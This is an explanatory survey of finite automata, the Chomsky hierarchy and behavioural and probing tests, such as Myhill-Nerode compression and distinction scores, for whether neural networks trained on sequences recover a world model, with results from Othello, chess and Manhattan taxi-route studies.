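# Finite automata and the Chomsky hierarchy as tests of whether neural networks represent world models

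## Finite automata, formal languages and the question of world models

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it from one state to the next according to fixed rules. Computer scientists and linguists have studied these machines since the middle of the twentieth century. They are the least powerful class of machine in the Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky. More recently, machine learning researchers have used finite automata as small, fully known worlds for checking what a neural network has learned.

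### What people mean by a world model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, which training sets using examples. A network trained only on lists of moves from a board game, without a board or the rules, might become good at continuing the lists with legal moves. It may have learned only surface regularities, such as which moves tend to follow which. Or its internal activity may contain something that corresponds to the position on the board and changes with it after each move. People who say that the network has a world model usually mean that it has this kind of internal representation of the position.

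The difference has practical consequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns from turn-by-turn directions for trips through a city. If the network recovered the layout of the streets, it could be used to map the city without a survey and to plan routes. If it learned only which turns usually follow which, it might still give good directions on ordinary trips but fail on an unusual one.

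The term "world model" is used loosely. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a world model is usually a component that predicts the next situation and the reward so that the program can plan. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the label is now also applied to video generators that do not model actions or rewards, and that no definition is generally accepted. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task, so strong results by one standard are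 little evidence of success by the other.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal activity into a simplified description of the world. Applying this definition requires a description of the world to compare with, which often does not exist. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the world consists of many people drawing with pen and paper, which nobody can write down as a mathematical object. In such cases, Li and colleagues suggest using descriptions that a person can understand, though they concede that this category is vague.

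When a tester does not know the true states, a failed search of the network's internals for a particular description is ambiguous. The network may lack a world model, or it may have one organized around quantities the tester did not think of. Good predictions are also inconclusive, because many different internal procedures can produce the same predictions on the examples tested.

One solution is to choose the world first. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the usual setup. The tester has a complete description of a world and uses it to generate sequences of legal actions from a hidden initial state. The network trains on the action sequences alone. The tester then checks whether what the network has learned agrees with the description.

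Researchers still disagree about the respect in which a network must agree with its domain to have a world model. Vafa and colleagues look only at behaviour, meaning the sequences a network would produce. Li and colleagues want to look inside the network. They object that a program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, which hardly amounts to a model of the game. The objection works for tic-tac-toe because no game lasts more than nine moves. It is weaker where sequences can be arbitrarily long, since no finite table can list them all, although a tester can only ever try finitely many. A working definition that allows for both views is that a world model is whatever in a network's behaviour or internals corresponds to the states of its domain and the rules for moving between them.

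### Strings, languages and automata

An *alphabet*, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A *string* is a finite sequence of those symbols, and Σ* is the set of all strings, including the empty one. A *formal language* is any subset of Σ*. The set of all legal chess games, written as lists of moves, is a formal language, and so is the set of all binary numbers divisible by three.

A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, is a 5-tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q0, F). In the standard definition, which Zhou (2024), in *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata*, sets out, the five parts are:

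- Q, a finite set of states;
- Σ, the input alphabet;
- δ: Q × Σ → Q, the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol;
- q0, the initial state, a member of Q;
- F, the set of accepting states, a subset of Q.

The automaton reads a string a1a2…an by starting in q0 and applying δ once per symbol, so its state after i symbols is δ(state after i − 1 symbols, ai). The resulting sequence of states is its *run* on the string. The automaton *accepts* the string if the run ends in F, and it *recognizes* a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language. A language is *regular* if some DFA recognizes it.

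A corridor of four rooms in a row can serve as an example. A walker starts in room 1, at the left end, and can move left (L) or right (R). Walking into an end wall makes the whole walk invalid, whatever moves follow. So Σ = {L, R}, q0 is room 1, and Q contains the four rooms and a fifth state, "reject", for walks that have hit a wall. F contains the four rooms, so the accepted strings are the valid walks. Vafa and colleagues also use a single reject state and make every other state accepting. The transition function fits in a small table.

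| Current state | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | reject | room 2 |
| Room 2 | room 1 | room 3 |
| Room 3 | room 2 | room 4 |
| Room 4 | room 3 | reject |
| reject | reject | reject |

On the string RRLR, the walker passes through rooms 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the automaton accepts. Two more steps to the right take the walker to room 4 and then into the wall, so the automaton rejects RRLRRR and every longer string that begins with it.

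The shorter string RR also ends in room 3, so the same continuations are valid after RR and RRLR. A state summarizes the past in the sense that knowing the state is enough to determine which continuations are valid. In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, each state of an automaton corresponds to a group of strings that have the same valid continuations.

The corridor also shows how easily a test can mislead. On a valid walk, the room number is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, so a linear function of the raw input can compute it. If a tester finds a linear function that recovers the room number from a network's internal activity, that alone doesn't show that the network has learned a world model. Li and colleagues guard against this mistake by calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts it directly from the input.

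### A switch and five cups

*State tracking* is the task of working out a system's current state from the sequence of updates applied to it. Accepting states do not matter for this task, and researchers often drop both them and the start state, which leaves a *semiautomaton*, (Q, Σ, δ). *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies several kinds of semiautomata, including a corridor much like the one above. In this version, a walker who meets a wall stays put, so every string is valid and the task is only to work out where the walker ends up.

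Another of their examples is a single bit, which behaves like a light switch. It has two states, off and on, and two inputs, "press", which toggles the light, and "wait", which does nothing. If the light is initially off, it is on exactly when the number of presses so far is odd. The order of the inputs makes no difference, but overlooking even one press among a thousand gives the wrong answer.

In the third small world, five cups stand in a row and each input swaps the cups at two positions. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps. The order of the swaps matters. If a ball starts under the first cup, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, but the same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. Counting how often each swap occurred is not enough to determine the final arrangement.

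Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, call this the shell game and note that it also occurs in computer code. If a program sets five variables to the numbers 0 to 4 and then repeatedly swaps their values, predicting what one variable holds at the end is the same problem as tracking the cups. Other kinds of assignment are easier to follow. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite-state problems into levels on this basis, from constants that a program sets once up to swaps.

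### The Chomsky hierarchy

Finite automata cannot recognize every language. If the corridor has a wall on the left but no end on the right, no finite automaton can recognize all and only the valid walks. An automaton with n states must reach the same state after two of the first n + 1 strings in the sequence R, RR, RRR and so on, say those with i and j steps, where i is smaller than j. If the walker then takes j steps left, the walk is valid after j steps right but runs into the wall after only i. Since the automaton was in the same state before the steps left, it must accept both walks or reject both, and it is wrong about one of them. Recognizing the valid walks in this corridor requires a memory that can grow with the length of the walk.

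In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky found that no finite-state process could serve as a grammar of English. In *On Certain Formal Properties of Grammars* (1959), he studied a series of restrictions on grammars that lead from Turing machines, the most general model of computation, through two intermediate types to finite automata. The resulting classes of languages are nested: every regular language is also context-free, every context-free language is also context-sensitive, and every context-sensitive language is also recursively enumerable. The examples in the table come from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022).

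| Class | Machine | Memory | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Only its current state | One or more 0s followed by one or more 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | Adds an unlimited stack, with only the top entry accessible | Palindromes, such as 0110 |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Adds a tape of limited length, with every entry accessible | Any word written twice, such as 011011 |
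| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Adds an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

The endless corridor belongs in the context-free row. A pushdown automaton can add a mark to its stack for each step right, remove one for each step left, and reject if there is no mark to remove.

Delétang and colleagues stress that every machine in the hierarchy has a finite-state controller, and that the levels differ in the memory attached to it. This is a good reason to start with finite automata, even for someone more interested in richer worlds. A network that loses track of a light switch is unlikely to manage a machine that has a stack as well as a state. Finite automata can also describe much larger worlds than the corridor. Chess has finitely many positions, so following a game is a finite-state problem, although the transition table is far too large to write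 out.

### Networks that predict sequences

Most of the networks in this research learn by *next-token prediction*. A token is one symbol of the input (in a language model, a word or part of a word). Given any string, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the network to make the tokens that came next in the examples more probable. A network trained on corridor walks receives only L's and R's, not room numbers.

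Types of network differ in how information about earlier tokens reaches the current one. A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the current token. This closely resembles how an automaton updates its state, and Liu and colleagues observe that an RNN can imitate any semiautomaton if its update rule can represent δ. However, an RNN must process tokens one after another, which makes training slow, and the influence of early tokens tends to fade during training.

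The *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, is an RNN with a second store of information and learned gates that control how much of the store to keep, overwrite or pass on at each step. The gates make it easier to carry information over many steps.

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models, does not pass a state from one token to the next. It processes all positions of the input at once in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw a weighted mixture of information from the others (in a next-token predictor, only from earlier ones). The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, which may be in the tens or fewer while the input has thousands of tokens, so it is far from obvious how a transformer could apply a thousand updates in order.

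A *linear RNN* is a compromise between the two designs. Its new state is a linear function of the old one, S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + B_t, where A_t and B_t depend on the current token. Two successive updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can combine updates in pairs, and then combine the pairs, without computing the states one at a time. Merrill and colleagues list several recent language models that mix linear RNN layers with attention layers, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear. In their own model, Olmo Hybrid, three layers of a linear RNN called Gated DeltaNet precede each attention layer.

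### Recovering one automaton, learning many

Once researchers specify the world as an automaton, they can replace the vague question about world models with two testable ones. The first is whether a particular trained network has recovered that automaton. Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers a DFA if, after every valid string, it allows exactly the continuations that the DFA allows. After RRLR, for example, a network that has recovered the corridor must allow R and LL and rule out RR and LLL.

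The other question is which automata a given type of network can learn at all. Researchers prove theorems about what an architecture can represent or, like Delétang and colleagues, train many networks on short strings and test which stay correct on much longer ones. The two approaches can give different answers because an architecture may be able to represent an automaton that training never finds.

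Whether a type of network can track a system's state does not settle whether a particular trained network does, or vice versa. An LSTM can track a walker through four rooms, but a particular LSTM may have learned the corridor badly because its training walks rarely went near room 4. Conversely, a network of a type that cannot follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps may still get every sequence of ten swaps right, and a tester who stopped at ten could not detect the limitation.

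## Testing whether a network has recovered a known automaton

Researchers first looked for world models in networks trained on board games. They checked whether the network's top prediction was a legal move and whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, could recover the position on the board. Both checks are still used, but a network can do well on them without having learned the rules of its world.

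### Legal moves and readable boards

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on the moves of 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so f1b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. A tester can therefore check whether the network tracks the board by giving it part of a game and a starting square, then seeing which ending square it predicts. Suppose there is a bishop on f1. If the network predicts g1, it has probably misidentified the piece, since bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2 when a piece of the same colour is there, it has probably lost track of the piece on g2.

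The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions from unfamiliar games, each 51 to 100 moves in. When prompted with the piece that the player actually moved next, the network gave a legal ending square as its top prediction 97.7% of the time. With other movable pieces, it did so 91.9% of the time. The network was worse at finding all the legal squares. If a piece had five, for example, the researchers counted how many of the network's five most probable squares were legal, and the network scored about 86% on this measure. They had expected this score to be lower than the other two, because people in real games play sensible moves and the network rarely saw the other legal ones.

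In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on championship games. Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they enclose in a line. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first network and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the random training games excluded every game with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

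They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, which was not much better than their result on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, against about 26% for the untrained network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

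### What counts as recovery

In the corridor of four rooms, a network's top prediction can always be legal even if the network doesn't track which room the walker is in. For example, a network could predict R after an even number of moves and L after an odd number. The walker starts in room 1, so after an even number of moves it is in room 1 or room 3, where R is legal. After an odd number, it is in room 2 or room 4, where L is legal. The prediction is therefore legal after every valid walk, but the network tracks only a single bit, like the light switch, and cannot tell room 1 from room 3.

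The definition of recovery by Vafa and colleagues rules this network out. For a state q of the automaton W, let L^W(q) be the set of all non-empty continuations that are valid from q. For a string s, let L^m(s) be the set of continuations that the network m can generate after s, which means that each token in turn has a probability above zero. The network recovers W if

L^m(s) = L^W(q) for every state q except the reject state, and every string s that leads to q.

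So the network must allow exactly what the automaton permits. The odd-even network fails because it never allows L in room 3, although the automaton permits it.

This definition covers whole continuations, but networks predict one token at a time. Vafa and colleagues therefore define *exact next-token prediction*, which means that after every valid string, the network gives positive probability to exactly the tokens that do not lead to the reject state. They prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if it has this property.

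If the network and the automaton allow the same continuations, they allow the same next tokens, because a next token is a continuation of length one. Conversely, suppose they allow the same next tokens after every valid string. Nothing leads out of the reject state, so a continuation is valid exactly when each of its tokens is valid at the point where it occurs. The network can generate the continuation exactly when each token has a positive probability at that point. The network and the automaton therefore allow the same continuations.

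Recovery is a demanding standard, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses a weaker one, *soundness*, which requires only that the network always choose a legal move. It cites a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that networks identical to the true world model are impossible to learn from samples, even for regular languages. It also cites a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that sound networks can be learned in theory under reasonable assumptions. Gold's result concerns learning methods that must work for a whole class of languages, so it does not prevent a particular network from recovering a particular automaton. Soundness is also a weak requirement in some worlds, since even the odd-even network is sound.

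### Why nearly exact prediction is not nearly recovery

Exact next-token prediction is equivalent to recovery, but the percentage of legal predictions does not measure how close a network has come to recovery. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs. They play until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row, so a move is legal whenever its column has space. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column.

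A network that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, can look almost perfect on a tall board. With n = 1000, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1000, and it has space in 1000 of these 1001 cases. All seven columns therefore have space in (1000/1001)^7, or about 99.3%, of states, and in those states every guess is legal. With the six rows of an ordinary Connect-4 set, a random guess would be legal only about 86% of the time, averaged over all states.

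The guesser succeeds because most states allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible later. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on only one board has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

Trained networks can have the same problem. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, the chess networks with large training sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. A program then played against them, choosing on each turn the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The program forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games. Similarly, all the street-navigation networks in *Next-Latent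 Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) scored 100% on the next-token test, although some had learned a more consistent map than others.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

A better test needs continuations long enough to distinguish between states. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, published in the late 1950s, guarantees that such continuations exist.

For a language L, call two strings x and y *equivalent* if, for every string z, either both xz and yz are in L or neither is. In other words, no continuation can tell them apart. This sorts all strings into groups, known as equivalence classes. In the form that Zhou gives, the theorem has two parts:

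- L is regular if and only if it has finitely many equivalence classes.
- L has exactly n classes if and only if the smallest DFA that recognizes it has exactly n states.

To see why, start with any DFA that recognizes L. Two strings that lead to the same state must be equivalent, because any further input then takes the machine to the same state for both. L therefore has no more classes than the DFA has states. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a new automaton, which moves from the class of x to the class of xa when it reads a symbol a. The choice of x within its class doesn't matter, because if x and y are equivalent, so are xa and ya. Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that the smallest automaton is unique and that each of its states corresponds to one class. Classical methods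 for identifying an unknown automaton also rely on this equivalence relation.

The corridor has five classes, one for each room and one for walks that have hit a wall. The continuation L separates room 1 from the other rooms because it is invalid only there, and R separates room 4 in the same way. Both moves are valid in rooms 2 and 3, so separating those rooms takes two steps. RR is valid from room 2 but not from room 3, and LL is the reverse. In a corridor of 100 rooms, separating the two middle rooms would take 50 steps. In the endless corridor, every distance from the wall is its own class, which again shows that no finite automaton is enough there.

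Testing only the next token is not enough to check whether a network tracks the state, unless every pair of states allows different next tokens. The theorem also implies that if an automaton has more states than it needs, some of them have exactly the same continuations, so no behavioural test based on continuations can show whether a network distinguishes them. The tester should therefore start with the smallest automaton for the language.

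### The interior and the boundary

For two states q1 and q2, Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill-Nerode interior* as the set of continuations that are valid from both states, and the *Myhill-Nerode boundary* as the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q1 but not from q2. "Shortest" here means that every earlier part of the continuation is in the interior, so the last token is the first one that is invalid from q2. The boundary of (q1, q2) contains different continuations from that of (q2, q1).

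To find the boundary of rooms 2 and 3, imagine two walkers, one in each room, who make the same moves. If both step right, they are in rooms 3 and 4. Another R then takes the first walker to room 4 and the second into the wall, so RR is in the boundary of (2, 3). If they step left instead, they are back where they started. The same happens if they begin with L and follow it with R. They can repeat LR and RL in any order, and as often as they like, before RR finally separates them. The boundary of (2, 3) is therefore

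`(LR|RL)*RR`

which is the usual notation for any number of LR or RL pairs, including none, followed by RR. By the same reasoning, the boundary of (3, 2) is `(LR|RL)*LL`.

The boundary is infinite even in this tiny world, so a tester has to limit the length of the sequences. Up to five moves, the boundary of (2, 3) has three members: RR, LRRR and RLRR.

A network has a boundary too. For two strings s1 and s2, it contains the shortest continuations that the network accepts after s1 but not after s2. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with a pair of scores. *Boundary recall* is the fraction of the true boundary that the network gets right, by accepting the continuation after s1 and rejecting it after s2. *Boundary precision* is the fraction of the network's own boundary that really is valid from q1 and invalid from q2. In symbols, with MNB for the boundary and "\" for "but not in":

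- recall = |MNB^W(q1, q2) ∩ (L^m(s1) \ L^m(s2))| / |MNB^W(q1, q2)|
- precision = |MNB^m(s1, s2) ∩ (L^W(q1) \ L^W(q2))| / |MNB^m(s1, s2)|

A large interior does not raise either score. In cumulative Connect-4, the random guesser accepts every continuation after every string, so it never distinguishes one board from another and its recall is zero.

### Compression and distinction

Two tests use these scores. The *compression* test uses two strings that lead to the same state, and a network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. A state has no true boundary with itself, so recall is undefined and the test reports only precision. Precision is 0 if the network's boundary contains anything, and Vafa and colleagues set it to 1 if the boundary is empty, as it should be. The *distinction* test uses strings that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall.

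A network can pass one test and fail the other. A memoryless network that always allows both moves in the corridor treats all walks alike. It therefore has a perfect compression score, since it treats walks that end in the same room alike, but its distinction recall is zero because it never separates walks that end in different rooms.

A network can also make the opposite error and treat one room as two. Suppose a network follows the rules of the corridor, except that it does not allow a walker who has just left room 4 to step straight back in. It might learn this from training walks in which nobody turned around there. The network never allows an illegal move, and it always allows at least one legal move. However, the walks RRLR and RRRL both end in room 3, and the network allows R after the first but not after the second.

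On the distinction test, this network has high recall but low precision. The walk R ends in room 2, and the walk RRRL ends in room 3. The network accepts RR, LRRR and RLRR after R and rejects all three after RRRL, so its recall is 1 for continuations of up to five moves. But the network's own boundary is R, LRRR and LRRLR. Its precision is 1/3 because only LRRR separates the rooms, while R and LRRLR are valid from both.

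The table gives the results for four imaginary networks. For compression, the tester takes continuations that the network accepts after RRLR and checks whether it also accepts them after RRRL. For distinction, the tester compares R with RRRL, using continuations of up to five moves.

| Network | Top prediction always legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
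| Follows the corridor exactly | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always allows both moves | No | 1 | Undefined (empty boundary) | 0 |
| Allows only R after an even number of moves and only L after an odd number | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbids an immediate return to room 4 | Yes | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Three of the four networks always predict a legal move, but only one has recovered the corridor. The last network would pass the compression test if the tester swapped the two walks, because whatever it accepts after RRRL, it also accepts after RRLR. A tester therefore needs to try many pairs of strings in both orders.

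### Sampling and the acceptance threshold

A real network has too many possible continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues use samples. In their best-known experiment, they train networks on taxi directions in Manhattan, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. To find two routes to the same state, they pick a random length and twice walk backwards that many steps from the intersection. For Othello, they simulate 1,000 random games and choose boards that at least two of them reached.

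The compression test generates 30 continuations from the network after the first route of a pair and checks whether the network also accepts each of them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. Checking more continuations can only reveal more failures, so the reported score is an upper bound on the true one. For streets, the distinction test builds the true boundary from continuations of five turns and estimates the network's boundary from 30 samples.

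The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes passes only if the network treats them alike in all 30 continuations. The score is the share of pairs that pass, and does not measure how similar the network's behaviour is after the two routes. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of revealing a disagreement, a pair would pass only about 55% of the time. A score near one half is therefore compatible with a network that treats the two routes alike in the great majority of continuations.

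The test also compares only routes of the same length, so a network whose rules depended on the length of the route as well as the intersection could still pass. Networks do sometimes depend on length. Many of the chess networks in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* became extremely unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the longest in their training data. In Othello the restriction is unavoidable, because every move adds one disc and two games can only reach the same board after the same number of moves.

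The tester also has to decide what it means for a network to accept a token. The formal definition requires only a probability above zero, but trained networks usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so the definition would make them all look like the memoryless network. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a token as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold, ε, which they normally set to 0.01. A continuation is accepted if all its tokens are. They apply the same rule when choosing the routes, which excludes routes containing tokens to which the network gives a very low probability.

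The threshold can greatly change the scores. The table shows results from a smaller set of trials with the network trained on random walks through Manhattan.

| ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a high threshold, a small difference in probability can count as a disagreement about which turns are legal. If the network gives a legal turn a probability of 0.12 after one route and 0.08 after the other, the pair fails at ε = 0.1 even though neither probability is negligible. As the threshold falls, the network accepts more illegal turns. Compression improves because the network accepts nearly every turn after both routes, but recall eventually drops sharply because the network no longer rejects the turns that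 distinguish one state from another.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has an incoherent world model at every threshold. None of the four rows has perfect scores, so by their definition the network has not recovered the map. But the scores at 0.0001 are much closer to perfect than those at 0.01, and someone who saw only the usual setting would underestimate the network, so it is sensible to report scores for several thresholds.

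The researchers also tried accepting the k most probable tokens, or the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds some value p. The random-walk network still did best overall, and no network recovered the map. The top-k rule suits this test poorly because it accepts the same number of moves everywhere. With k = 2, even a perfect corridor network would appear to allow a step into the wall from room 1.

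*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes the threshold as "ad hoc" and avoids it by looking only at the move the network chooses. An illegal choice after a valid sequence is then conclusive evidence of an error. But this method cannot detect a network that wrongly rules out legal moves, such as the odd-even network, which the distinction test detects immediately.

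### What a behavioural test and a probe can establish

Compression and distinction require only the true automaton and the probabilities that a network assigns to tokens, so testers can apply them to any type of network and compare the results. One genuine counterexample shows that a network has not recovered the automaton. A perfect score is weaker evidence, since it means only that the tester found no counterexample among the samples. When a network fails, testers cannot tell from its behaviour alone what went wrong inside it.

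Probes give information about a network's internals, but a successful probe is easy to overinterpret. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network relies on it. The information may be left over from earlier processing.

A probe may also be accurate because it has learned to work out the state itself, even if the network doesn't represent it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorizing. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes tend to have low selectivity, so their high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to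 the network. This matters for the Othello study, where only the nonlinear probes worked well. The comparison with an untrained network is somewhat reassuring, because the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong there.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took the poor results of their linear probes as a sign that the network did not represent the board linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later argued that the same network did.

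Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe can read by changing the activations and watching what the network does. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that could never arise in a real game, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

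*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports a different result for chess networks. It tests them against an opponent that tries to make the probe misread the board, on the theory that a network with a wrong picture of the board would make illegal moves. This opponent sometimes produced fewer illegal moves than normal play. When networks with large training sets did make illegal moves against it, the moves were usually also illegal on the board that the probe reported, so a misread board does not explain most of them. The researchers also found that the directions in the activations that affected the probe were almost unrelated to those that affected the next move, and they conclude that in most of their networks the board that the probe reads has no causal role in the prediction. However, they examined only the last layer, while the Othello experiment changed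 activations from the middle of the network onwards, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

A probe and a behavioural test gave conflicting results for the same Manhattan network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used a probe to read the current intersection from the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network at the end of each route. The probe found the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined from the compression test, including the 94 pairs on which the network failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was at most four moves away. It was 0.167 when the destination was 61 to 99 moves away, although the probe still found the correct intersection at the start of nearly every continuation.

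Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network usually represents the correct intersection at the end of both routes but stops doing so during the long continuation. This fits an earlier result from Vafa and colleagues, who found that the same network scored 100% on compression when they tested only the next turn and 50% when they tested full continuations. Beckmann and colleagues also tried correcting the network's position after every move by adding the activation pattern for the true intersection. This raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, which supports their explanation but leaves many failures.

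Despite their finding, the network has still failed to recover the map, because recovery requires the right continuations at every length and the network gets lost on long trips. But the finding changes how to interpret a low compression score. A low score can mean that the network mistakes one place for two. The score can also be low when the network identifies the place correctly both times, as it did here. A tester can partly distinguish these possibilities by reporting compression separately for short and long continuations. Reading the position from the activations at each step can then show where along the way the network goes wrong.

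## Results on street maps, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the compression and distinction tests to street directions, Othello games and seating puzzles. In each domain, they found models that did well on the older checks but badly on these tests. Researchers have since disputed what the failures mean, especially for the street map.

### The Manhattan experiment

The street data come from records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. The researchers reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next, and labelled every street with one of eight compass directions. The networks are trained without a map, on sequences that each give an origin and a destination, then the directions of the trip, such as "N" or "SW", and an end token.

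The researchers made three training sets from different kinds of route:

- *Shortest paths*: the shortest route between the start and end of each taxi ride (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths*: the routes that would be shortest under 50 random patterns of traffic (31 million routes).
- *Random walks*: 3 to 100 random legal turns from a random intersection, with the end of the walk as the destination (91 million routes).

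The researchers used transformers with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For each training set, they analysed the one that predicted unseen routes better, which was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The shortest-path network found the shortest route for 97% of pairs. Someone who saw only these results would probably conclude that it had learned the map. The table compares two older checks with the new tests at the usual threshold of 0.01.

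| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal predictions are rounded, and no network was perfect. The two networks trained on efficient routes failed both new tests. The random-walk network almost always distinguished different places, but after two routes to the same place, it allowed different continuations half the time. The shortest-path network's compression score was lower at intersections with more two-way streets.

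### Redrawing the map

Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations to see what kind of city its directions implied. A program then drew a map from the routes, keeping intersections in their real positions and using real streets wherever a route matched them. When a route took a turn that did not exist, the program added a false street to whichever nearby intersection allowed the largest number of the route's later turns. In the main version, an intersection could have at most four outgoing streets, and a false street could be at most half a mile long.

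The map from the random-walk network had many false streets. Some pointed in impossible directions, such as a street labelled northwest that ran east, and others would have required flyovers.

A network with a good map might also produce false streets if it made occasional random errors. To test this, the researchers changed one direction at random in about 20% of a set of correct routes, which matched the network's share of invalid routes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes.

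This comparison makes random errors an unlikely explanation, but it matches only the number of faulty routes, not where the errors occur or how many each route contains. A network with an accurate internal map could still generate routes that produce a bad map if it lost track of its position on certain kinds of trip and kept going.

The random pairs were also harder than the training trips. Beckmann and colleagues found that they were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine for the random walks used in training. In their own trials, the random-walk network reached the destination on 81% of trips and made an illegal turn on 8.5%, so at least half of the failed trips broke no street rule. But the harder trips are only part of the explanation, because when Vafa and colleagues drew the pairs the same way as in training, more than 95% of the routes were valid, yet a map made from 50,000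 of them still had impossible streets.

### Detours

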